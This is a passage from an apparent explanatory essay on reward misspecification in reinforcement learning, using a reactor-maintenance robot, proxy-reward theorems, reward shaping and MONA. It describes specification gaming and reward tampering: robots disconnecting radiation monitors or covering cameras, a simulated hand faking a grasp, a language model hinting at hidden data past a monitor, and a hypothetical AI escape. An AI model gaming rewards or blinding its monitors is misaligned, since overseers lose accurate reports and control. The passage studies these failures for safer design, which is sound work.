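| Highest true value | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 11.55 | 17.32 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the good start, a quarter of the budget is unused. The robot may first use it to increase output and containment, which brings true value close to its maximum. After that, it can gain more reward only by reducing bystander safety. Each further cut in safety adds less reward than the one before, and the final cut, from 1 to 0, adds only 0.07. A designer watching the reward sees it rise throughout.

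The paper's first theorem generalizes this outcome. If a proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it contains, then in any state where the robot settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value.

Suppose the robot settled in a state where bystander safety was still above its minimum. Raising any attribute uses more resources, so lowering safety slightly would free some, and the robot could use part of them to increase output. The new state would be feasible and have a higher reward, because the reward counts output and ignores safety. The original state therefore didn't have the highest reward, and the robot would not have settled there. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute and any formula for the proxy.

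### How low the true value can go

When an attribute falls to its minimum, the loss may be small if the designer cares about it only a little. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit.

The condition is that, for every number u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have a true value of at least u form a compact set, ignoring the floors for now. A set is compact if it contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So a robot that keeps pushing the world one way must eventually either run out of budget or bring true value below u.

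If the condition holds, maximising any proxy of this kind leaves true value at or below any chosen level u, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. A floor is low enough if it lies below a level B, which depends on the proxy, the attribute and u. If the condition fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy and a route to its maximum along which true value keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

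The proof of the harmful direction extends the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest reward among them. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute slightly and use the freed budget to raise its reward, as long as that attribute is above its floor. The new state has a higher reward than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The same is true of every feasible state with a still higher reward.

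The reactor example cannot show this because its budget depends on the square of the safety level, so a level of −3 would use as much of the budget as a level of 3. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives a two-attribute example that does in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The true value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, but the robot maximises only happiness. Happiness cannot pass 4.32, however little beauty remains, because 2 to the power 4.32 is about 20. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the robot ends at a true value of 4.25. If the floor were −10, it would end at about −5.7, and a lower floor would make the result worse still.

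Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. Each further unit of budget spent on an attribute must add less value than the one before, and the added value must shrink towards zero. Many things people want from a machine plausibly behave like this.

### Floors and the limits of the theorem

Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

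Showing that a reward drives down an omitted attribute is not enough to establish that the designer ends up worse off. In the reactor example, the robot finishes at 14.14 wherever it begins, so an owner who began at 5, 5, 5 loses 0.86, while an owner who began at 4, 4, 4 gains 2.14. The lowest level the attribute can reach matters as much as the starting point. If solid walls guarantee a bystander safety of at least 1 whatever the robot does, the robot ends with 7.04, 7.04 and 1, worth 15.07. Even the owner who began at 5, 5, 5 then comes out slightly ahead. The theorem shows that an omission would be ruinous if the attribute could fall far enough, but whether it can depends on physical features such as walls and windows.

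The condition is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. If every state is worth at least some number m, then the collection for u = m contains every state the cost function allows. Lowering an attribute never exceeds the budget, so that collection is unbounded and therefore not compact.

But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't stop a robot from making them worse. Suppose the reactor's owner measures value as

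V = 1 / (1 + e^(15 − x − y − z)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The start at 5, 5, 5 is worth 0.50 on this scale, the state with the highest reward 0.30 and the best state 0.91. The robot behaves exactly as before, and the owner still loses. Neth makes the point with a similar curve, and adds that unlimited scales of value cause trouble of their own in decisions under uncertainty.

Neth therefore replaces compactness with two conditions about where the good states lie. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true value keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor. A robot that settles has pushed all of these attributes to their floors, so its final state cannot be one of the best. The reactor example satisfies this condition because its best state has a bystander safety of 5.77, which is above the floor. The robot's final state has a true value 3.18 lower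 than the best state's, a shortfall Neth would call the ideal proxy loss. This is also the most true value the owner should give up to have the robot maximise true value instead.

The condition fails in another of Neth's examples, where x + y may be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y and the robot maximises y. If neither x nor y can go below 0, the robot drives x down to 0 and y up to 5, which is the best state available. The designer cares about x, but a unit of y adds twice as much value as a unit of x.

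Minimal Balance does not determine whether the robot improves on the starting state. Under Neth's other condition, Actual Balance, maximising the proxy must eventually leave the designer worse off than doing nothing. This condition holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. With bystander safety at 0, the reactor can be worth at most 14.14, so the start at 5, 5, 5 meets the condition and the start at 4, 4, 4 does not. If all three attributes start equal, each must be above about 4.71 to meet it.

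Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states. An owner who cannot put a number on a stranger's safety can still ask whether any amount of extra output would make up for losing that safety entirely. But the argument now depends almost entirely on the answer, because the harm follows in a single step from Actual Balance and the first theorem. An owner who rejects Actual Balance has no reason to accept the conclusion. The conditions also concern only where the robot ends up, so a robot that stops early may do only good.

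### Changing the reward along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways of avoiding the loss. For both, they also assume that U and C are smooth, that U has no increasing returns and that C has no falling costs.

One approach is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its present level. If the proxy also gives the rewarded attributes exactly the value the designer does in that situation, every gain in reward is an equal gain in true value. Starting with all three attributes at 5, such a robot keeps bystander safety at 5 and stops at 17.25. Protecting the omitted attributes is difficult because nobody has named them for the robot. Penalties for side effects are meant to approximate this protection by discouraging change in general.

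The other is to let the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because a sufficiently destructive robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward before the designer can react. The only safe choice is therefore to switch it off at once.

The results improve if the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it takes from an omitted attribute only to pay for more of a rewarded one. The designer then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity,

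(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the extra true value that one more unit of budget buys when spent on attribute i. In the reactor example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attribute has the highest sensitivity. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, any small gain in reward that an efficient robot makes is also a gain in true value.

Suppose the reactor starts with an output of 7, a containment of 5 and a bystander safety of 4, worth 16 in total. Their sensitivities are 0.071, 0.100 and 0.125, respectively. A designer who can reward only two attributes should choose containment and safety, the two attributes with the highest sensitivities, and omit output for now. As the robot shifts resources, the order of the sensitivities changes, so the designer has to change the reward to match. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot works slowly compared with the people who correct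 it, a requirement close to Wiener's.

Combining the two methods leads to the best state. In each round, the designer rewards the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. Starting from 7, 5 and 4, the robot first balances output and safety at 6.12 each, with containment frozen at 5, for a total of 17.25. The designer then freezes safety and rewards output and containment, which settle at 5.59 each. This raises the total to 17.30, and further rounds bring it closer to 17.32.

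Neth doubts that anyone could follow this recipe. The designer would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, but people use proxies because they can't do this. The robot would also have to keep the frozen attributes constant, including those that are hard to measure. He finds a weaker rule more plausible, in which the designer runs the robot and stops it when things get worse overall. This won't find the best state, but the designer only needs to know whether things are getting better or worse.

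Neth admits that even a sense of direction may be hard to get. Harm can arrive late or have causes unrelated to the robot. The nut gives almost no signal, because it seldom hits anyone and an owner watching for trouble mostly sees a plant that restarts sooner.

### A reward that names everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that including every attribute in the reward, such as bystander safety, is not enough if the reward sets the wrong trade-offs between attributes.

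They study tradeoff proxies, which are continuous rewards that rise with every attribute the designer cares about. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, so that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit, then a tradeoff proxy that brings true value to some level η or lower exists exactly when some state on the frontier has true value η or less. True value must end up that low for every way of optimising the proxy, in the limit of unlimited optimising power.

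In the reactor example, the frontier consists of the states that use the whole budget. The worst of them puts everything into a single attribute, as in 10, 0, 0, and is worth 10. A fairly ordinary-looking reward leads there:

R = 2x² + y² + z².

Each unit of budget earns 2 points when spent on output and 1 point when spent on anything else, so the robot spends all of it on output. This leaves no containment and no bystander safety, even though the reward rises with bystander safety. The result is worse than the 14.14 the owner would get from a reward with no safety term.

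Milder mistakes do less harm. With a reward of 2x + y + z, the robot ends with an output of 8.16 and 4.08 of each of the other two quantities, worth 16.33. This is better than both starting states, even though the reward gives safety half its proper weight. With 10x + y + z, the final state is worth 11.88. In this example, including bystander safety in the reward but weighting it badly can be much better or much worse than leaving it out, depending on the size and form of the error. An injury penalty set too low fails for the same reason.

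Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by an AI agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some reward that rises with both leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Still, a reward that includes everything the designer cares about guarantees that the agent heads for the frontier. The reactor could be at 0, 0, 0, but no reward that rises with all three attributes would take it there. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst feasible state only if no other feasible state is better or worse than it in every respect. Cross and colleagues consider such cases possible but not very natural.

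The theorems prove that harmful proxies exist, but the paper states that this doesn't make such proxies likely. Estimating the likelihood would require a probability for each reward that a training process might produce, which the paper's model does not include.

In another example from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that causes a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0 will cause the crash. It disagrees with people about only one setting in four, and with ten switches it could disagree about one in 1,024 and still choose the worst. This happens only if the error falls on the worst setting and raises it above all the others. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues build a harmful proxy by adding a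 very narrow spike at the worst state. They call this construction not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

### Machines with no trade-off

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering any attribute the reward omits frees resources for the attributes it includes. Real machines often don't work this way. Suppose a plant has a spare cooling circuit, so technicians can take a vacuum chamber out of service while the reactor keeps running. Filling the chamber slowly then doesn't reduce output, so a robot rewarded for output gains nothing by breaking the chamber open to fill it faster.

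This removes the incentive to cause harm but adds none to avoid it, so the policy may still learn either procedure, as it could when the reward ignored time.

Sometimes damage to an omitted attribute also lowers the robot's reward, for example when an injury leads to a long shutdown. In another case from the reactor thread, a robot has to unscrew a stuck bolt. It levers the bolt with a large crowbar, braces against a vacuum chamber and bends the chamber enough to make it leak. The leak doesn't affect a reward that counts only the bolt, but a leak that stops the reactor would lower a reward that counts the next month's output, which gives the robot a reason to brace against something else.

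Even where there is a trade-off, it may end well before the omitted attribute reaches its minimum. A procedure that aimed the nut at a crowd would be far more dangerous than the robot's shortcut but would save no more time, so training would not favor it. In the model, each further loss of safety frees a little more budget, so safety falls to its minimum. The first theorem is a good guide to a real machine only while each further loss still frees something that the reward measures.

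A designer can therefore look for dangerous omissions by listing the scarce resources that raise the reward, such as time, energy, force and money, and asking which unrewarded activities use them. In a power station, many of those activities are precautions. Slow venting, a cordon outside the window and a second inspection can all delay the restart, and a robot rewarded for output gets more reward by skipping any that do.

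## Rewarding each step and rewarding the final result

Designers could divide a maintenance robot's job into small tasks, such as moving a box or freeing a bolt, and reward each one separately instead of rewarding the plant's output. The robot would then have no reason to hurry the restart, but each small reward would still omit some of what the designers want.

### Small tasks and whole jobs

Hobson gave three examples in the LessWrong exchange. A robot that has to move a box across a laboratory sets off an explosive, and most of the box's remains land in the right place. The robot with the crowbar frees its bolt but leaves a vacuum chamber leaking. Another robot dissolves the bolt with a chemical, and during a later task something else reacts with the residue and produces a toxic gas.

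All three robots complete their task. The training program stops counting reward when the task ends, so a robot loses no reward for damage that matters only afterwards. Hobson argued that rewarding the whole job, a running reactor, would prevent many of these accidents, because robots would then lose reward for damage that stops the reactor.

Rewarding the whole job protects only what the job needs. If the toxic gas makes a technician ill but the reactor keeps running, the robot still gets its full reward. The nut also still flies out of the window.

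A longer job also gives the robot more plans to choose from. In a few seconds, a robot can do little more than pick up a box or knock it over. Over several months, it can take many preparatory steps that make sense only together and may lead somewhere nobody foresaw. Hobson expected whole-job training to produce fewer senseless accidents but more of these deeper problems. One of his examples was a robot that obtains computer chips and programs a second AI, which then escapes.

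His opponent preferred tasks that are short, self-contained and within a human worker's ability. A robot that has practised with a hundred kinds of bolt will probably manage a new one that falls between them. Engineers can run such a task thousands of times and measure how often the robot fails, while keeping people out of reach. If events stop matching the simulator's predictions, the robot can call a person. The opponent pointed out that warehouse robots already handle packages in small, separate tasks.

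That is a good argument for work that divides cleanly, but the solvent example shows how a division can fail. Each task is safe on its own, so separate tests would never produce the gas. Engineers would have to inspect what the first task leaves behind and know what the second will bring into contact with it. Hobson also doubted that much engineering divides so neatly. For example, after someone spills coffee into a laptop, a repairer has to test the parts to find which need replacing. Somebody also has to check every small task, which uses some of the labour the robots save.

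### Why designers reward progress

Designers who want only the finished job often add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. They do this because an untrained robot moves more or less at random and learns nothing from a reward it never receives. If a job has ten stages and random movement gets through each of them one time in ten, the robot will finish by luck about once in ten billion attempts.

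Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used them to teach a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. When the arm received reward only for stacked bricks, it never learned the task. The team therefore added rewards for earlier stages:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
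|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1 |

The arm learned to stack from the ordinary starting position only when the team also added rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

The team gave the arm the grasping reward when the brick was 3 cm up, assuming that the arm had to be holding it. At one point while designing the rewards, they measured the height from the wrong place on the brick, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies as the underside. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the underside, and collected the reward without lifting the brick.

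In another failure, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With the values in the table, holding the brick for all 150 steps earns at most 37.5, while stacking the bricks by the halfway point earns 75 in the second half alone, so holding on is a poor policy even by the robot's own reward. The same comparison applies to the flipped brick. In both cases, the shaping reward probably led the arm to a policy that scored better than slight variations of it, and training stopped improving there even though a much better policy existed.

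Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping rewards. They started each practice attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained policy, so the arm was often close to finishing. Rewarding only stacked bricks was then enough, with less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated arms. In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, their trained policy for the full task succeeded 95.5% of the time. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, later taught physical robots to stack objects of different shapes using data the robots had collected themselves, with no simulator or human demonstrations.

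Designers who reward only the final result still have to describe it correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a full description of the stacked brick would include that it is the right way up and that its underside lines up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Stacking still earned the highest reward in the Lego task, but some shaping rewards give the highest total to a useless policy. A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes a robot footballer that earns extra reward for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball add up to more than the reward for a goal, so the robot vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

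A maintenance robot could do the same with a bolt. Suppose it earns 10 points for removing the bolt, which ends the task, and its designers add 1 point each time the tool makes fresh contact with the bolt. If the robot alternately touches and leaves the bolt for 100 steps, it makes 50 contacts and earns 50 points. If it removes the bolt after one contact, it earns 11 points, so training favours repeated tapping.

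Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For moving from s to s′ by action a, the robot receives the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The robot gains when it reaches a more promising state and gives the gain back when it leaves.

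Suppose there is no discounting, and let Φ be 1 while the tool touches the bolt and 0 otherwise, including after the task ends. Each contact now earns 1 point and each release loses 1, so 100 steps of tapping earn nothing. Removing the bolt earns 1 for the contact, loses 1 when the task ends and earns the original 10. Tapping still earns nothing with discounting. If γ = 0.99, a contact earns 0.99 and the release one step later loses 1, which is worth 0.99 at the time of the contact.

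The same cancellation happens in any task. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ. The first term is the same for every policy because they all begin in the same state. The last term shrinks towards zero in an endless task with discounting, as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, designers can remove it by giving every end state a potential of zero. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it can't change which policy is best.

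*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that this is the only form that keeps the best policy the same in every possible task, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling. Other forms caused some well-known failures. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on a simulated bicycle that earned reward for driving towards a goal but lost none for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still earn reward under the potential-based form, but looping can't raise the total.

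An inaccurate potential still leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potentials can therefore come from a neural network that interprets images and text, even though it makes mistakes. Rewards that a language model writes without basing them on a potential don't have this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can give an agent a reason to delay finishing.

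Even with the guarantee, a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential for the agent's first estimates of future reward. Practice should correct poor first estimates, but that takes time.

The corrections could also cause more failures early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers an agent that crosses a grid containing deadly lava. The potential is more negative the further the agent is from its goal. Death ends the attempt and resets the potential to zero, so stepping into the lava brings an immediate positive reward. Over a whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But the training method gives most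 weight to rewards in the near future, so the paper predicts more deaths early in training. On a physical robot, this could break more equipment.

### Shaping does not repair an omission

By the theorem, adding potential-based rewards doesn't change which policy is best under the reward as written, so it doesn't correct for anything that reward leaves out. If the designers of the reactor robot add such rewards for each completed stage of the repair, the totals for both procedures change by the same amount, and the dangerous procedure's total is still 400 higher.

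They can't use the potential to protect the passer-by either. Suppose they set it to −50,000 in every state where someone has been injured. The robot loses 50,000 when the nut hits somebody, but it gets all of it back when the job ends and the potential returns to zero. The injury penalty has to be part of the main reward to change the ranking.

### When a means becomes an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that treat a useful intermediate state as good in itself. They distinguish a state's reward r from its value V*. The value measures how much reward above the long-run average the best policy can expect when it starts from that state. A proxy r̂ conflates the two if, apart from rescaling it or adding a constant,

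r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The larger β is, the more the proxy rewards good prospects in place of actual results.

Their example has three states, which could describe a robot that overhauls pumps. While the robot waits for a pump, it receives a reward of 0, and at each step a pump arrives with probability ε. While the pump is open on the bench, the robot receives −1 per step. It can either finish the job at the next step, which earns a large reward M and returns it to waiting, or leave the pump open. If it leaves the pump open forever, its average reward is −1, the worst possible.

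Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that finishes every pump needs about 102 steps for each and averages a reward of 0.97 per step. An open pump has a high value because a reward of 100 is only one step away. With β = 0.05, the proxy therefore gives about 3.9 for every step with an open pump, but only about 1.0 per step on average for finishing every pump. Training with this proxy teaches the robot to open the first pump and never finish it.

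Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen with even the slightest conflation. For any fixed minimum β above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The rarer the final reward, the smaller the β needed to keep the robot at the halfway point. With the numbers above, any β over about 0.02 is enough, but if a new pump arrived after two steps on average, β would have to exceed about 0.58.

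The theorem applies only to this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think few real rewards will fit their definition of conflation exactly. They give a similar case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. An agent with a reward learned from people's judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

A state's value makes an excellent potential, however. Klassen notes that setting Φ equal to V* would make learning easy. Potential-based shaping rewards an increase in value once and takes the reward back if the robot retreats, whereas the proxy that conflates value with reward gives the value again at every step, so the robot can collect it by standing still.

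### Judging each step by its prospects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to reward single steps without giving up long jobs. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, which allows an agent to discover long plans that nobody understands. Under MONA, the training program credits each action only with

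r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The agent can still learn a plan with many steps, but training encourages a preparatory step only if the overseer can see its use. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent gains nothing from controlling later states or later rewards, whereas an agent with ordinary training does.

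They tested this in a simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was meant to push one box into the hole, and the attempt ended when the camera detected the box going in. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each step. An agent that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. With approvals based on the intended behaviour, an agent that optimised only one step at a time pushed in a single box. When the researchers made the approvals less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approvals, they could find a number of steps at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

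MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. Setting off the explosive beside the box is a single action with an immediate reward, so the overseer has to recognise the danger and disapprove strongly enough to outweigh that reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. An overseer who doesn't know about the later chemical reaction would still approve of the solvent.

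The approval also has to come from a prediction made before anyone sees the outcome. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. In one version, they based the approval on the decision that a second, unchanging model made after reading the rewritten application. The first model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrite.

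Farquhar and colleagues write that if the overseer lets the agent finish the job in a perfect simulator and bases approval on the results, the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the reactor example, an overseer who looked only at the simulated output and radiation would approve of breaking open the chamber.

MONA can also make agents less capable, because they don't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players until after the game. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and would improve monitoring of those systems first.

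An overseer who judges each step in advance could still approve breaking open the chamber. MONA discourages steps whose benefit the overseer can't see, but this step has an obvious benefit, since it saves four hours. To withhold approval, the overseer would have to foresee where the nut will go.

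## Rewards computed from sensors and learned judges

In a hand-written simulator, the training program can look up what the robot has done and score it. If the simulator models a tritium leak, it has to track the escaping gas, so the exact amount is in the computer's memory. A physical plant has no such record, so the reward has to come from instruments, people or a model that judges video. A robot can sometimes get better readings or ratings from these sources without improving the plant.

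### Radiation released, detected and reported

The radiation term in the reactor robot's reward could refer to the radiation released, the radiation that reaches a detector, or the number the detector reports. The designer cares about the amount released, but a training program on a physical machine receives only the reported number.

Tritium's radiation is so weak that about 6 millimetres of air stops it, so a tritium monitor typically draws air through a tube into a measuring chamber. If the robot repairs a leaking seal, the plant releases less tritium, less reaches the chamber, and the reported number falls. If it blows clean air at the tube's inlet, less tritium reaches the chamber but the plant releases as much as before. If it disconnects the monitor's cable, the reported number falls to zero while tritium still flows into the chamber.

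Suppose the seal leaks 10 units during a job, and an undisturbed monitor's reading equals the amount released. The penalty is 100 points for each unit and 1 point for each lost megawatt-hour. These figures are illustrative.

| Action | Output lost (MWh) | Released | Reaching the detector | Reported | Points lost, using the release | Points lost, using the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the seal alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
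| Repair the seal | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Blow clean air at the inlet | 25 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,025 | 35 |
| Disconnect the monitor | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,005 | 5 |

The repair scores highest when the reward is computed from the release, but disconnecting the monitor scores highest when it is computed from the monitor's report. With the report-based reward, a penalty above 4,750 points per unit would make the repair score higher than the clean air, but no penalty would make it score higher than disconnecting the monitor, because a disconnected monitor reports zero.

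A reading can even fall as the radiation rises. A Geiger counter, which measures more penetrating radiation, misses particles for a short time τ after each one it detects. In a simple model, every particle that arrives during this time extends it. If n particles arrive per second, the counter then reports

m = n·e^(−nτ)

counts per second. With τ at a ten-thousandth of a second, 10,000 particles per second produce about 3,700 counts, and 100,000 produce fewer than five. A robot penalised for the count would gain by making such a leak ten times worse. Many instruments detect the overload and raise an alarm, but the alarm helps only if the reward program takes account of it.

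A robot trained in a simulator gains nothing from these tricks if its reward is based on the true release. If engineers then copy the policy to the plant and stop training, the robot is not later rewarded for disturbing the monitor. The incentive appears if they continue training on the physical machine, or if they compute the simulator's reward from a simulated version of the plant's monitor.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions can't affect the task specification. The assumption holds in a sandboxed simulator, but in the physical world the specification is a program on a computer or a preference in a person's head. They call an agent's changes to either one "reward tampering". Blowing clean air at the inlet is milder interference, since the reward program still runs as written but receives a misleading number.

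### People who judge from video

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward with human judgement. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that explain these choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

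e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

For example, a difference of 2 in the first clip's favour corresponds to a probability of 88%. The policy trains on the network's rewards while people continue to compare new clips.

Learning a reward from human comparisons works well for behaviour that people recognise easily but struggle to define. A simulated one-legged robot learned backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a much less elegant flip.

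The same post describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

The simulator held the exact positions of the hand and the object, but the reward depended on what people could see from one camera. Practising in a simulator therefore doesn't prevent this error if the reward comes from pictures of the simulated world. Training made positions that earned approval more common, without any plan to deceive. A position that only looked like a grip was presumably easier to find than a firm grip.

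A person watching video also can't directly see torque, the twisting force at a robot's joints. The standard versions of the simulated tasks that Christiano and colleagues used include a penalty for large torques, but the team removed it because it would not represent the preferences of someone watching the clips. The owner of a physical robot might care a great deal about torque, because large torques wear out gears and crush parts.

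The judges were instructed in writing to consider only events they witnessed in the clip. This is sensible advice for comparing two ways of walking, but in the reactor example, a judge who followed it would see a valve open and have no reason to mark the clip down for an injury outside the building.

### Buckets over the cameras

Hobson used the example of the buckets over the cameras to make a point about reviewing plans. Covering a camera can also raise the robot's reward, depending on how the training program scores a missing view.

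Putting a bucket over a camera helps a robot that loses points whenever the camera shows damage, but hurts one that earns points only when the camera shows a finished repair. A reactor reward probably contains both kinds of term. The robot earns nothing until the electricity meter registers output, but a radiation monitor that sends no signal is treated as showing no leak. The robot therefore gains by blocking the instruments that detect harm and leaving the meter alone. In the *MONA* experiment, an agent benefited similarly from blocking a camera with a box, because the camera's only effect was to end the attempt.

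Christiano and colleagues left a pair of clips out of the training data if the judge could not compare them. Under that rule, a robot that hides its work receives no direct penalty. For a pendulum-balancing task, however, they told judges to rank a visible, upright pendulum above one that was out of sight. Counting a missing view as a bad result removes the gain from hiding, but it also penalises a robot for steam on the lens or a broken camera.

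Firing the nut out of the window is a different fault from using the buckets. Computing the same reward from the true state of the world distinguishes the two. The reward falls for the robot with the buckets, because the damage now counts. It stays at 9,400 for the robot that opens the vacuum chamber, because the reactor works and does not leak. Better instruments would therefore correct the first robot's behaviour but not the second's.

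Adding a missing harm to the reward can give the robot a reason to disturb the sensor that measures it. Suppose the designer adds the earlier penalty of 50,000 points per injury and uses a camera outside the window to count injuries. The dangerous procedure then scores 8,900 on average, below the 9,000 of the ordinary one. If the robot can cover the camera by giving up one hour's output, the dangerous procedure scores 9,300 and is again the higher-scoring choice. The designer therefore needs to measure each added harm in a way the robot can't easily disturb.

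### Reward code written by language models

Many designers no longer write their reward programs by hand. Eureka, a research system from 2023, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and of the simulator's variables. The model writes several reward programs. Eureka trains a policy with each and returns the training results to the model, which then writes improved versions. The resulting rewards worked better than human-written ones on a variety of simulated tasks.

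*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes Text2Reward and Language to Rewards as related systems. It reports that later evaluators such as CoRe and GRAPE combine generated code with other judgements.

Reward code of this kind can use the simulator's exact state, so it avoids the measurement problem during simulated training. It can still omit things. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a target, and the language model writes

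r = −d − 0.01·|a|,

where d is the puck's distance from the target in metres and |a| is the size of the motor command. Each step the puck spends 30 centimetres away costs 0.3 points, while raising the command from 1 to 2 for one step costs only 0.01. The reward favours a hard, early blow, even if it chips the puck. The term for motor commands looks like a safety term, but it doesn't measure the speed of the puck or the force of the impact.

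Repeatedly rewriting the reward program helps fix faults that reduce success. If pucks keep stopping just short of the target, the problem shows up in the training results, and the next program can add a bonus for arriving. Chipped pucks don't reduce success, so the system doesn't select for a gentler reward unless its test also counts damage. A simulator can easily compute a limit on force, but the designer has to think to ask for one.

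### Models that judge video

Generated code is harder to use on a physical robot, which has no direct access to variables such as the puck's exact position. Researchers therefore increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text together. The model receives a video and an instruction, and its output becomes the reward.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such judges to grade attempts from 1 to 5. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the team created failures and partial successes by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success when paired with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. On a benchmark of 2,831 videos with human-checked grades, the larger judge was off by 0.665 of a grade on average, the smallest error among 22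 models.

The team then used the judge to train a physical robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
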